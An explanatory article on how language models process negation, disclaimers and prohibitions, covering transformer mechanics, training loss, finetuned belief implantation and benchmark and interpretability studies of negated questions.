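# How language models process negation and disclaimers, and why a warning may fail to suppress a claim

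## Negation, disclaimers and how a language model reads and learns text

Negation turns a statement into its denial. English does this mostly with small words such as "not" and "never", but a writer can also deny a claim with a separate notice that a passage is false or fictional. For large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, a denial can appear in the prompt, which is the text a model reads when it answers, or in the text the model learned from. In the second case, any effect of the denial is stored in the model's internal settings, because the model no longer has the text itself.

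People who see "this story is false" above a story usually discount it. Whether a language model does the same depends on the denial's wording and position, and on whether the model is reading the text or being trained on it.

### One claim, four ways

Take a claim about an invented town: the lighthouse at Port Ellery burned down in 1911.

| Form | Text | Where the denial stands | Is the claim still a full sentence? |
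|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion | The lighthouse at Port Ellery burned down in 1911. | No denial | Yes |
| Negation | The lighthouse at Port Ellery did not burn down in 1911. | Inside the sentence, next to the verb | No |
| Disclaimer | The following report is false. The lighthouse at Port Ellery burned down in 1911. | In another sentence, sometimes pages away | Yes, word for word |
| Prohibition | Do not mention the fire at the Port Ellery lighthouse. | No denial of the claim | No, only a phrase that names its subject |

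The negation changes the sentence itself. A reader has to combine "not" with "burn down", and the result tells them less than the assertion did, because the lighthouse may have burned in 1912, may have fallen into the sea, or may still be standing. Negated questions require more work. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "What is not the capital of Spain?" A good answer has to be a city other than Madrid, so the reader needs the same knowledge as for the original question, namely what sort of thing a capital is and which one Spain has.

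The disclaimer doesn't change the wording of the claim, so someone who started reading at the second sentence would see no warning. The reader has to remember the disclaimer, apply it to each sentence it covers, and work out where it stops applying. Even when a claim is labeled "false", the reader can't tell which part is false. Port Ellery might have no lighthouse, or its lighthouse might have burned in a different year. Weaker labels such as "unreliable" or "fiction" leave even more uncertainty, since an unreliable report can be right and a novel can describe a real fire.

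The prohibition on mentioning the fire restricts what the reader may say. It doesn't deny that there was a fire and, if anything, "the fire" presupposes that there was one. The reader has to recognise the topic to avoid it, and the instruction names it.

These differences matter when a model gets something wrong. If it writes "the lighthouse burned down in 1911" after reading the negation, it has misunderstood a sentence. If it writes this after the disclaimer, it may have interpreted every sentence correctly but lost track of the disclaimer. If it writes this after the prohibition, it has disobeyed an instruction, though the claim may well be true. Fixing one of these failures won't necessarily fix the others.

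### Kinds of negation, and how far they reach

Linguists define negation broadly, as a relation between an expression and another whose meaning is "in some way opposed" to the first. Tan and Blanco (2026) take this wording from Horn and Wansing in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*. Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues (2025) classify the main forms in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers*. The most familiar is syntactic (or sentential) negation, which uses a separate word such as "not", as in "the lamp was not lit". Affixal negation uses a prefix or suffix, as in "unlit" or "careless". Some verbs, such as "refuse", "lack" and "deny", have a negative meaning without any visible marker.

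Negation takes more care with quantifiers, the words for how many. In "Nobody saw the fire", the denial applies to every person in town, while "Not everybody saw the fire" allows any number of witnesses short of the whole town. In logical notation, with $S(x)$ for "x saw the fire", the first is $\forall x\, \neg S(x)$ and the second is $\neg \forall x\, S(x)$, which has the same two operators in the opposite order.

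Negation is common. Tan and Blanco cite counts in which over 28% of sentences from books and roughly 9% of sentences in Wikipedia contain it. For their own collection of Wikipedia sentences, they used 214 negation cues, of which 167 are affixal, 36 are single words and 11 are phrases such as "no longer". "Not" accounts for about 42% of their single-word examples, while "unable", the most frequent affixal cue, accounts for about 10% of the affixal examples. Affixal cues are harder to detect automatically because, for example, "a-" negates in "atypical" but not in "attention".

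The wording of a negation can affect a model's accuracy even when the meaning stays the same. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models what follows from sentences containing words like "probably", and varied how the questions expressed negation, for example "incorrect" or "not correct". They report accuracy gaps of up to 64 percentage points between questions with identical meaning. They acknowledge that tone may explain some of this, since "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like an invitation to agree. Even so, a test that uses only "not" is weak evidence of how a model handles other forms of negation.

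Negation also has a scope, the stretch of a sentence it applies to. "The keeper did not leave because of the fire" can mean that the keeper stayed because of the fire, or that the keeper left for some other reason. A reader has to use context to decide whether "not" covers the leaving or only the explanation. Yoon and colleagues screened their negated questions for ambiguity of meaning before testing models on them. That is sensible, since an ambiguous question has no right answer to score, but it means that a model's errors on such a test come from unambiguous sentences.

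Petcu and colleagues define scope as the part of a sentence whose meaning the negation alters. A disclaimer has no scope by that definition, because it applies to other sentences. Most research on negation concerns negating words within a sentence, so its findings may not carry over to a warning at the top of a document.

### From tokens to a prediction

A language model predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe tokens as words or parts of words. English tokens correspond fairly closely to words, while a 12-word German title in their textbook splits into 27 tokens. "Not" is usually its own token, but a prefix like "un-" may be part of a longer token, in which case no token contains only the negation.

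The model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer, which keeps one running vector at every token position. This is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: each layer reads from it and adds its own output back in. The final vector at a position is therefore a sum, which Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, write in essentially this form:

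$$h_{\text{final}} = e + \sum_{i=1}^{L} (a_i + m_i)$$

Here $e$ is the token's starting vector, $L$ is the number of layers, and $a_i$ and $m_i$ are the outputs of the attention heads and the MLP in layer $i$.

Attention heads move information between positions. At position $i$, a head assigns a weight $\alpha_{ij}$ to each position $j$ up to and including $i$. The weights add up to one, and the head's output is

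$$o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices that the model has learned. The weights determine where the information comes from. The matrices determine what the head copies and how it writes the copy into the stream. This is how "not" can affect the representation of a verb two words later, or a warning can affect a sentence two pages later.

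An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that processes one position in the text at a time. It transforms the information that attention heads have already brought to that position, and it can't access other positions.

Elhage and colleagues point out that because components add to the residual stream, information stays there unless a later component removes it, for instance by writing its negative. The word "not" therefore doesn't erase "burn down". Both leave traces in the stream, and some attention head or MLP must have learned to combine them into the opposite meaning.

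Where a disclaimer appears also matters, because the vectors these models compute at each position can reflect earlier tokens but not later ones. A model can use a disclaimer at the start of a report when processing every word that follows. If the disclaimer comes at the end, the model has already processed the report as though it were ordinary text, and the correction can affect only what comes afterwards.

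At the last position the model multiplies the final vector by another learned matrix to produce one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(t) = \frac{e^{\ell(t)}}{\sum_{v} e^{\ell(v)}}$$

where $\ell(t)$ is the logit of token $t$ and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

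Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is $e^{\ell(a)-\ell(b)}$, so Zhou and colleagues measure the effect of a "not" by how much it changes the logit difference between two candidate answers. The output has no separate slot for marking a claim as false, so a denial has to act by shifting the logits. The model can either lower the logits of the denied answer and related answers (suppression) or build a representation of what is not the case and promote that (construction).

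### Reading and training

Everything so far describes how a model processes text in its prompt. The model's weights, the learned numbers in its matrices, stay fixed while it does this. The prompt changes only the context and the temporary vectors that the model computes from it, and Jurafsky and Martin note that whatever the model learns this way is lost when the conversation ends. A denial that works "in context" therefore works only while it is in the prompt.

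Training changes the weights. The model goes through a text and at each position assigns a probability to every possible next token; the loss measures how little probability it gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of $T$ predictions,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_{t+1} \mid w_1, \ldots, w_t)$$

where $w_t$ is the token at position $t$. In the toy example above, if the next word is "all", with probability 0.44, that position contributes about 0.82 to the sum. If it is "that", with probability 0.08, the contribution is about 2.5. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts the weights by small steps in the direction that lowers the average.

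If the training data includes the disclaimed report from Port Ellery, the loss falls when the model gives more probability to "1911" after "burned down in", exactly as it would for the bare assertion. The loss formula has no term for truth. The sentence "The following report is false" enters the formula both as tokens to predict and as context for predicting later tokens, but the formula doesn't require the model's prediction of "1911" to depend on that context.

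The negated version differs because the training text never contains the sentence "the lighthouse burned down in 1911", although it still contains "lighthouse", "burn down" and "1911" close together.

Developers can also exclude some tokens from the loss. In instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer requests, the loss covers only the response, and the request serves only as context. Whether the model is trained to write a warning therefore depends on whether the warning is in the response or the request.

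Most of a model's training is pretraining, on enormous quantities of text from the web and elsewhere. Finetuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of texts, often with the same loss. It may update all the weights, or a cheaper method may update only some small additional part. The usual cheap method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction to it, so that the model computes with

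$$W' = W + BA$$

The matrices $B$ and $A$ are long and thin, so they hold few numbers. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights, while a correction of rank 16 needs only 131,072, less than 1% as many. Together, $B$ and $A$ are called an adapter, and removing it recovers the original model. While attached, the adapter acts on every prompt, including prompts unrelated to the texts it was trained on.

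### What it means for a model to believe something

Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can have beliefs. The experiments on denial can leave this question open because they use an operational definition, under which a model believes a claim if it answers, reasons and acts as if the claim were true across many kinds of question. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) measures this by testing how far an implanted claim spreads to related tasks, how well it survives challenge, and whether the model represents it internally as it represents true statements.

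By this standard, a single direct question is weak evidence. If a model finetuned on the Port Ellery report answers "1911" when asked when the lighthouse burned down, it may have learned little more than that "1911" comes after "burned down in". The question also presupposes the fire and asks only for its date.

A direct question can also mislead in the other direction. Slocum and colleagues finetuned a model on documents stating that gravity weakens with the cube of distance (the true law uses the square). The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. Someone who ran only one of these tests would have concluded either that the model was thoroughly convinced or that the training had no effect.

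A more informative test is to set a task that the claim would affect, without mentioning the claim. Slocum and colleagues took a model finetuned on the falsehood that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F and asked it for things like code for a smart oven. In the Port Ellery case, one could ask for the age of the present tower, or for a draft of the council's insurance history, and check whether the answer mentions or implies a fire.

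## How well current models answer negated questions

Negation in the prompt is the easiest kind of denial to test, because a researcher only has to add "not" to a question and see whether the answer changes. The first such tests on transformers gave language models a reputation for ignoring the word. Newer models ignore it less often, but how much they have improved depends on the kind of question.

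### The early probes

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, tested BERT, an early transformer that predicts missing words, and other models of its time. They took statements of fact with a word blanked out and inserted a negation. The larger version of BERT completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". In most of their data, the models ranked possible words almost the same way for the original and negated statements, with a correlation above 0.85 between the two rankings.

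Kassner and Schütze acknowledged that their test was limited because the models couldn't decline to answer. "A beagle is not a type of ___" has thousands of true completions, with little reason to choose any one of them. BERT could learn negation with the right training. On a small artificial set of sentences such as "x is good" and "x is not bad", it got only about 20% of unseen cases right after learning to fill in blanks. After being finetuned to label sentences as true or false, it got all of them right.

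Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, tested BERT on sentences from psychology experiments. Given "A robin is not a ___", BERT assigned a higher probability to "bird" than to "tree", and it made the same error on every simple negated sentence in the set. In people, an electrical brain response about 400 milliseconds after a word also indicates that "bird" is the expected ending, although anyone with time to think would judge the sentence false.

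Ettinger then tried 16 more items, some of which sounded natural, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy". The larger BERT gave the true ending a higher probability in all of the natural negated sentences but in none of the stilted ones, such as "Vitamins and proteins are not very bad". Ettinger suspected that the natural sentences were more like BERT's training text. The sample is tiny, but the result is a reason to check whether the questions in any later benchmark resemble ordinary language.

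Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, found that larger models were more likely to complete a negated fact with the word that the negation ruled out, a pattern known as inverse scaling. On inference problems, where the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, size had almost no effect. Instruction tuning helped much more. On one set of inference problems with added negations, GPT-3 scored 27% and its instruction-tuned successor InstructGPT scored 64%, although InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 at completing negated facts. ChatGPT did well in a small trial, and Truong and colleagues warned that their main findings might not hold for newer models.

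Other work supports that warning. Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, tested four model families with three ways of prompting. With weak models and prompts, accuracy fell as model size increased. With stronger ones it fell and then recovered, and with the strongest it rose throughout. Varshney, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating and Addressing Hallucinations of LLMs in Tasks Involving Negation*, found that LLaMA-2-chat and similar chat models of that period still often made things up on four kinds of task with negation.

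Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Roots of the Negation Problem*, wrote inference problems in English, Czech, German and Ukrainian, in pairs that differ in negation. Their results suggest that larger models handle negation better, contrary to the earlier work. Accuracy was also higher in languages with fairly fixed word order, such as English, than in Czech or German, so English results may overstate how well models do in other languages.

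### Paired questions, with and without "not"

Yoon and colleagues ran the most direct test of recent models. They took prompts from six existing benchmarks and created up to four negated versions of each, using "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". PopQA and RippleEdits test recall of facts, PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds test reasoning about invented people from supplied documents, and GQA and PTR ask about images. RippleEdits uses unfinished sentences such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not", and the other five use questions.

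They generated 126,756 pairs by rule and had GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, check each negated version. It rejected 17% of them, mostly because the negation changed more of the meaning than it should. "Never" caused most of these rejections because it implies something about time. For example, "What is never the capital of India?" isn't quite the negation of "What is the capital of India?" They kept 52,743 of the remaining 105,048 pairs for the final test.

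Each model answered the two questions of a pair separately. Yoon and colleagues then applied three metrics in order:

1. Original accuracy is the share of ordinary questions that the model answered correctly.
2. Answer change rate is the share of those correct cases in which the negated question got an answer with a different meaning.
3. Category preservation rate is the share of changed answers that were still the right kind of thing, such as a city for a question about capitals.

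The models did well on the third metric. When they changed their answer, the new one was of the right kind in 87% to 98% of cases, so they rarely responded to "not" with something irrelevant. But they often repeated their original answer. Across eight models, the average repetition rate ranged from 37% for Gemma 3-27B, an open model from Google, to 71% for Llama 3.1-8B. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%.

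| Source | Pairs kept | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemma 3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts) | 37,426 | 45% | 34% | 32% |
| RippleEdits (facts, as unfinished sentences) | 14,150 | 56% | 49% | 55% |
| PhantomWiki (invented people) | 5,668 | 61% | 33% | 30% |
| SynthWorlds (invented people) | 840 | 68% | 65% | 57% |
| GQA (images) | 15,912 | 39% | 26% | 23% |
| PTR (images) | 31,052 | 43% | 31% | 28% |
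| Average of the six | | 52% | 40% | 37% |

*How often each model repeated a correct answer after negation, calculated from the answer change rates of Yoon and colleagues.*

The average gives each source equal weight, so SynthWorlds counts as much as PopQA despite having far fewer questions. Without SynthWorlds, the figures would be 49% for Luna and 35% for Sonnet 5, which is better but still poor. The high rates on invented people also mean that the problem isn't limited to facts memorised in training.

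Comparisons between models are rough, because each repetition rate covers only the questions that the model first answered correctly. Sonnet 5 answered 54% of the questions correctly, and Gemma 3-27B answered 45%. Within the Gemma 3 family, though, repetition fell from 61% to 53% to 37% as model size rose from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters. Truong and colleagues saw the opposite trend in an older generation of models.

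Luna also graded the answers, including its own, but this probably did little harm to the main result. Three of the researchers labelled 240 pairs of answers from Gemma 3-12B by hand. Their majority verdict on whether an answer was a repetition agreed with Luna's in 98% of the cases that both had judged.

However, a changed answer can still be wrong. If someone has been both a footballer and a coach, a model could answer "footballer" to the original question and "coach" to the negated one. The second answer would count as a change, but it is wrong because the person has also been a coach. Yoon and colleagues avoided this problem for PhantomWiki by keeping only questions with a single answer. They describe no such rule for the other sources, so the repetition rate for those sources may understate the failures.

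### When a model is more likely to repeat itself

Yoon and colleagues found that models repeated their original answer to a negated question more often when they were more confident in that answer, on average across the six open models. A model that is sure of the capital of Spain, for example, would tend to be worse at avoiding it. The strength and shape of the relationship varied from model to model. The researchers measured confidence by the average log-probability of the tokens in the original answer. They trace the repetition to an internal process that lowers the original answer's score, but sometimes not by enough to remove it from first place.

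The other pattern is that a model tends to give the same favourite answer to negated questions within a category, such as "Paris" when asked for a city that is not the capital of some country. Paris is a correct answer for Spain but not for France. Gemma 3-12B repeated its answer to the original question in about 47% of cases when that answer differed from its favourite, and in about 66% when the two were the same. Yoon and colleagues found more repetition when the answers matched in 42 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark they could compare.

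Some of this second pattern may come from the way they measured it. They identified each model's favourite from its answers on the same test, including repetitions. If a model often repeats "football" when asked which sport someone does not play, those repetitions help make "football" its most frequent answer to negated questions, so the favourite is partly a result of the repetition it is supposed to explain. Choosing the favourites from a separate set of questions would remove the problem.

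### Is "What is not the capital of Spain?" a fair question?

Few people would ask this question. Someone who heard it might assume the speaker misspoke and answer "Madrid", or ask what they meant. A chatbot has even more reason to treat it as a typing error, since its users make many.

The checks on the benchmark don't establish whether models misread the negation or charitably assume it is a mistake. Yoon and colleagues told the judging model to assess grammar, not naturalness, and to pass questions that would be unusual in conversation. One question that passed was "Who by no means influenced the field of work of Vail Thorne?" They also didn't measure how people answer the questions, so there is no human repetition rate to compare with the 40% or 52%. Stating in the prompt that the "not" is deliberate would help to separate the two explanations, but they don't report testing this.

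Some evidence suggests that charity isn't the whole explanation. If models were mainly repairing odd questions, they should do better on RippleEdits than on PopQA, because "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not" is an ordinary way to start a sentence. But all three models in the table above repeated themselves more often on RippleEdits. The comparison is imperfect because the two sources contain different facts, and chat models don't often have to finish a sentence.

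Conversational readings clearly matter for yes/no questions. On Hasan and colleagues' benchmark, for inferences with words like "probably", Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 79% when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid" but only 18% when it used "not correct" or "not valid". Guessing would score about 50%, so at 18% the model was reliably giving the opposite of the expected answer. Its share of "yes" answers rose from 24% with the first wording to 85% with the second.

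This pattern would appear if the model took the "not correct" questions as invitations to agree. Under that reading, about 82% of the same answers would be correct. "Does it not follow that...?" is easily read the same way, and accuracy on it across all 29 models was 29%, compared with 49% to 58% for the other main ways of negating the question. Not all of these answers should therefore be counted as failures to process "not".

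Yes/no tests are also hard to interpret because many models lean towards one answer whatever the question. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, correctly answered almost 100% of the non-negated questions whose answer was "yes" but only 3% of those whose answer was "no". To expose this bias, Hasan and colleagues scored each model by the lower of its accuracies on "yes" and "no" questions. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 50%. On non-negated questions alone, 10 did, so most of the weakness was present even without negation.

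### "They should not rob the store"

In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) tested whether negation changes a model's moral judgments. They gave 16 models 14 dilemmas and asked them to agree or disagree with a proposal. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The proposal was that he should rob the store in some prompts and that he should not in others.

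Elkins and Chun counted a model as endorsing the action in a dilemma, such as a robbery, if it agreed that the person should do it or disagreed that they should not. On this measure, four small open models endorsed the action 24% of the time when the prompt used "should" and 77% of the time when it used "should not". Hasan and colleagues summarise this result as models endorsing "prohibited actions".

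The models disagreed with "should not" 77% of the time, so they agreed with it 23% of the time, almost exactly as often as they agreed with "should". This suggests that they rejected about three quarters of proposals whether the wording was "should" or "should not". Elkins and Chun call this failure negation-blindness, but it doesn't show that the models favored robbery. The audit also found 100% endorsement for proposals like "not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store". These proposals change much more than one word, and Elkins and Chun caution against attributing that figure to negation alone.

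They also had people read 198 of the responses. Of the 102 that the automatic measure counted as endorsements, 39 weren't, and in most of those the model's explanation opposed the action. After this correction, endorsement across all the models was 34% for "should" and 26% for "should not", so the apparent jump disappeared. Endorsement changed less in larger commercial models, even on the automatic measure. It rose from 25% to 34% in the American group and fell from 37% to 21% in the Chinese group.

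The proposals were all opinions about what someone else should do, not instructions to the model, and Elkins and Chun say they didn't test whether models obey prohibitions. A model could respond erratically to "he should not rob the store" and still comply when a developer writes "do not give legal advice", or the other way round.

### Time to reason, and a stated meaning for "not"

The models in the audit had to give their verdict before their explanation, so the explanation could not affect the verdict. xAI's Grok-4.1 comes in versions with and without built-in reasoning. Elkins and Chun found that the largest swing in endorsement between any two wordings was 0.47 without reasoning and 0.20 with it, a reduction of 57%. This is only one pair of models, and the measure includes the compound proposals, but the difference is large.

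Hasan and colleagues switched reasoning off wherever they could. Yoon and colleagues don't report their reasoning settings or the prompts they used to get answers, which is a serious gap for Luna and Sonnet 5. Their internal analysis of the open models examines the last token of the prompt, where the model is already forming its answer. This suggests that at least those models answered directly. A model that first writes "the user wants a city that is not the capital" might well avoid answering "Madrid". Until someone runs the benchmark with reasoning on and off, its repetition rates are best read as describing answers given without reasoning first.

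A harder test of logic gave much better results. Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, built NAF-Bench to find out whether models can apply a stated rule for what "not" means. It concerns default negation, where "not P" holds because nothing establishes P, much as a court treats a defendant as not guilty unless someone proves guilt. The rule becomes contentious when statements depend on each other's absence. Suppose Ana attends a meeting if Ben does not, and Ben attends if Ana does not. There are two consistent outcomes, one with Ana and one with Ben. Logicians have several ways to answer the question "Does Ana attend?":

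- On the credulous reading the answer is yes, because she attends in at least one consistent outcome.
- On the skeptical reading it is no, because she doesn't attend in all of them.
- The well-founded reading leaves it undefined.
- A fourth reading, called SLDNF, follows a step-by-step search for a proof, which here goes round in circles and never ends.

Bao and colleagues generated 120 sets of rules, used logic software to find the correct answer under each reading, and put the rules into plain English. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly under all four readings. OpenAI's older o4-mini was nearly perfect except on the well-founded reading, where it scored 81%. It would correctly identify the loop as undefined but treat "undefined" as "false" in later steps. Three open models scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the reading.

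Claude Sonnet 5 made no errors on these puzzles, even though it repeated its answer to 40% of the negated questions in the benchmark of Yoon and colleagues. It can therefore reason correctly about "not", at least when the prompt defines the word and the model works through the steps. Bao and colleagues inspected the written reasoning of both top models and found that the models had applied the stated rule. But written reasoning isn't sufficient by itself. DeepSeek-R1 32B, an open model trained to reason at length, scored only 31% on the well-founded reading.

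## How a transformer computes "not", and why the original answer can still win

A model that answers without writing out its reasoning has to process "not" in a single pass through its layers. For many facts, that pass resembles addition. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", "Colosseum" raises the scores of things connected with Rome and Italy, "country" raises the scores of countries, and both raise the score of "Italy". Zhou and colleagues point out that negation can't work this way. In "not an amphibian", the word "amphibian" raises the score of "frog", but "not" can go in front of almost anything, so it doesn't raise the score of any particular answer by itself. If the model only added the two effects together, it would answer "frog".

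Researchers look for suppression and construction in how models complete prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". With suppression, the model would raise the scores of animals in general and then lower those of amphibians, leaving "dog" ahead of "frog". With construction, the model would use "not an amphibian" to directly raise the scores of other animals, such as mammals and birds, including "dog". Both routes can produce the same answer, so telling them apart requires looking inside the model.

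Earlier work gave some reason to expect suppression. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (Yan and Jia, 2025) studied how two chat models list three cities in a country, songs by an artist or films with an actor. At each step, the MLPs raised the scores of all three answers, including those already listed. Attention heads in the late layers then attended to the earlier answers and lowered their scores. But those heads acted on answers that were in the text. The prompt about amphibians doesn't contain "frog", so a head that lowers the scores of the words it attends to would lower the score of "amphibian", and something else would have to extend the effect to "frog".

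### The right direction but the wrong answer

Zhou and colleagues wrote 162 questions in four formats each, making 648 pairs of prompts. In each pair, the positive prompt contains "indeed" ("An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a") and the negated one contains "not". Each pair has one correct answer to the positive prompt, $y_+$ ("frog"), and one to the negated prompt, $y_-$ ("dog"). They tested six base models (models without instruction tuning) of about 7 billion parameters each.

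Both of their measures use the logit difference between two answers, $a$ and $b$, on a prompt $P$:

$$\Delta(P; a, b) = \ell_P(a) - \ell_P(b)$$

Accuracy on negated prompts is the share of pairs in which the model gives "dog" a higher logit than "frog" after "not":

$$\Delta(P_-; y_-, y_+) > 0$$

Sensitivity is the share of pairs in which "not" moves the model towards "dog", whether or not "dog" ends up ahead:

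$$\Delta(P_-; y_-, y_+) > \Delta(P_+; y_-, y_+)$$

Suppose the positive prompt gives "frog" a logit of 8 and "dog" a logit of 3, and the negated prompt gives them 6 and 5. The logit of "dog" minus the logit of "frog" goes from −5 to −1, which cuts the odds of "frog" against "dog" from about 148 to 1 to less than 3 to 1. That is a large response to one word, and the pair counts towards sensitivity. But "frog" still has the higher logit, so the model gets the negated prompt wrong.

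This was the usual pattern. The six models scored 92% to 97% on positive prompts and only 45% to 58% on negated ones, where guessing would score 50%. Their sensitivity to negation was above 95%, so they register "not" almost every time, but it often fails to change which answer ranks first.

Sensitivity is less demanding than accuracy because it counts any shift in the right direction, however small. Some of that shift may come from the word "indeed", which could make "frog" more likely than a plain prompt would. Accuracy can be too harsh, because a model whose top prediction is "mammal" fails if it scores "frog" above "dog". When Zhou and colleagues averaged over several possible answers to each prompt, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 53% and 64%. This is still far below accuracy on positive prompts, so the gap doesn't depend on an unlucky choice of animals.

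### From "not" to "not an amphibian"

Zhou and colleagues traced the successful part of this process in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and in Mistral-7B.

In the early layers, attention heads copy information about "not" to the position of "amphibian". To show this, the researchers trained a simple linear classifier to tell negated prompts from positive ones using the model's vectors at the last token of the negated phrase. By layer 4, it classified almost all new prompts correctly.

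However, a classifier can find information that the model never uses. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, studied how six open models translate negated sentences. Their classifiers detected negation across a much wider range of layers than the range where editing the vectors changed the translation. The layer 4 result shows that information about "not" has reached "amphibian" by then, but only an intervention can show that this information affects the answer.

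Zhou and colleagues used two interventions to find the layers that carry negation to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. In path patching, they ran the negated prompt but replaced the attention output of a few layers with the output from the positive prompt. If the preferred answer flips from "dog" to "frog", those layers were carrying the negation. The second method, which they call attention sink ablation, stops a token from attending to anything except itself and the first token, a start marker with no meaning. Attention heads tend to attend to the first token when they are otherwise inactive. In this dataset, 64% to 80% of the last token's attention already went to those two positions, so the ablation removes the information a head takes from other tokens without putting the model in a completely unfamiliar state.

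Both methods pointed to the model's middle layers. In Llama, accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply when the ablation covered the layers around layer 14.

To see what these layers contribute, the researchers used the logit lens, which multiplies an intermediate vector by the model's output matrix, as though it were the final vector, to show which tokens that vector favours. The attention output favoured "solid" when the prompt described something as "not" a gas, "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". These words describe what is left after the exclusion, as construction predicts. The researchers also found some suppression. For example, when the negated phrase concerned Europe, tokens such as "Europeans" were among those with the lowest scores.

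To count such cases, they had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, judge the tokens that layers 10 to 18 most strongly promoted and demoted. In over 80% of examples, at least one layer promoted something related to "not Y". In over 30%, at least one layer demoted something related to Y. Both kinds of evidence were most common at layer 14, which the interventions had also identified. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model uses both methods and that construction matters more.

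The counts are good evidence that construction occurs, but weaker evidence that it is the main mechanism. For construction, the judge could search the top ten tokens in each of nine layers, which gave it 90 chances to find a match, and the example in its instructions treated "Remaining" as evidence for "not biodegradable". The count also covers only negated prompts. If "America" scores highly after a prompt about places that *are* in Asia too, its score may reflect the topic of continents and not the negation. Finally, the counts measure how often an effect appears, not how large it is, so suppression could be rarer but stronger.

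In the last step, MLPs mostly between layers 17 and 25 turn the general idea into specific answers. To study this step, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a vector into a small number of learned directions that are often easier to interpret. With "not in Asia", where attention had favoured "America", one direction in a later MLP favoured "England", "London", "USA" and "Paris". For operating systems that are not open source, another favoured "Windows" and ".exe". The evidence is weakest for this step. The researchers inspected about 20 prompts by hand, with around 50 directions for each, and found interpretable directions of this kind for eight.

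### Late attention that favours the original answer

Even when a model has built "not an amphibian" by the middle layers, it often answers "frog". Zhou and colleagues attribute this to attention heads in later layers that raise the score of the original answer even when the prompt contains "not". They call these shortcut heads because the heads seem to follow the association between "amphibian" and "frog" regardless of the rest of the sentence. Research on prohibitions has found similar heads that amplify the words a prompt forbids.

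To test this, the researchers applied the attention sink ablation to every layer from a chosen starting layer to the last. Accuracy on negated prompts rose in all six models, even though removing half of a model's attention would be expected to make it worse.

| Model | Positive prompts | Negated prompts | Sensitivity | Negated prompts, late attention ablated | Ablation starts at layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
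| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% | 17 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% | 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% | 28 of 36 |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% | 27 of 42 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% | 18 of 32 |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% | 21 of 32 |

*Accuracy and sensitivity in the tests of Zhou and colleagues. The ablation results use the best starting layer for each model.*

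The ablation reduced accuracy only slightly on positive prompts, where attention up to that layer was already enough for near-normal accuracy. So for these prompts, the later attention layers hurt accuracy more than they helped.

The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best starting layer on the same prompts that they report. Even at that layer, the model got about a third of the negated prompts wrong, so late attention explains only some of the failures. The method also disables every head in the affected layers, so it can show that something in those layers favours "frog", but not that a few specialised heads are responsible.

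Zhou and colleagues also looked for the origin of the shortcut in OLMo 2, an open model with saved checkpoints from different stages of pretraining. Accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early in training, then recovered and levelled off. The early fall suggests that the model had learned to prefer the original answer, because a model that was guessing would have stayed near 50% throughout, not just in the final scores. A model would plausibly learn the link between amphibians and frogs before it learned how "not" affects it. But OLMo 2 was sensitive to negation from an early stage, and the researchers tracked only its answers, not the heads, so they can say only that the shortcut heads could have formed at that time.

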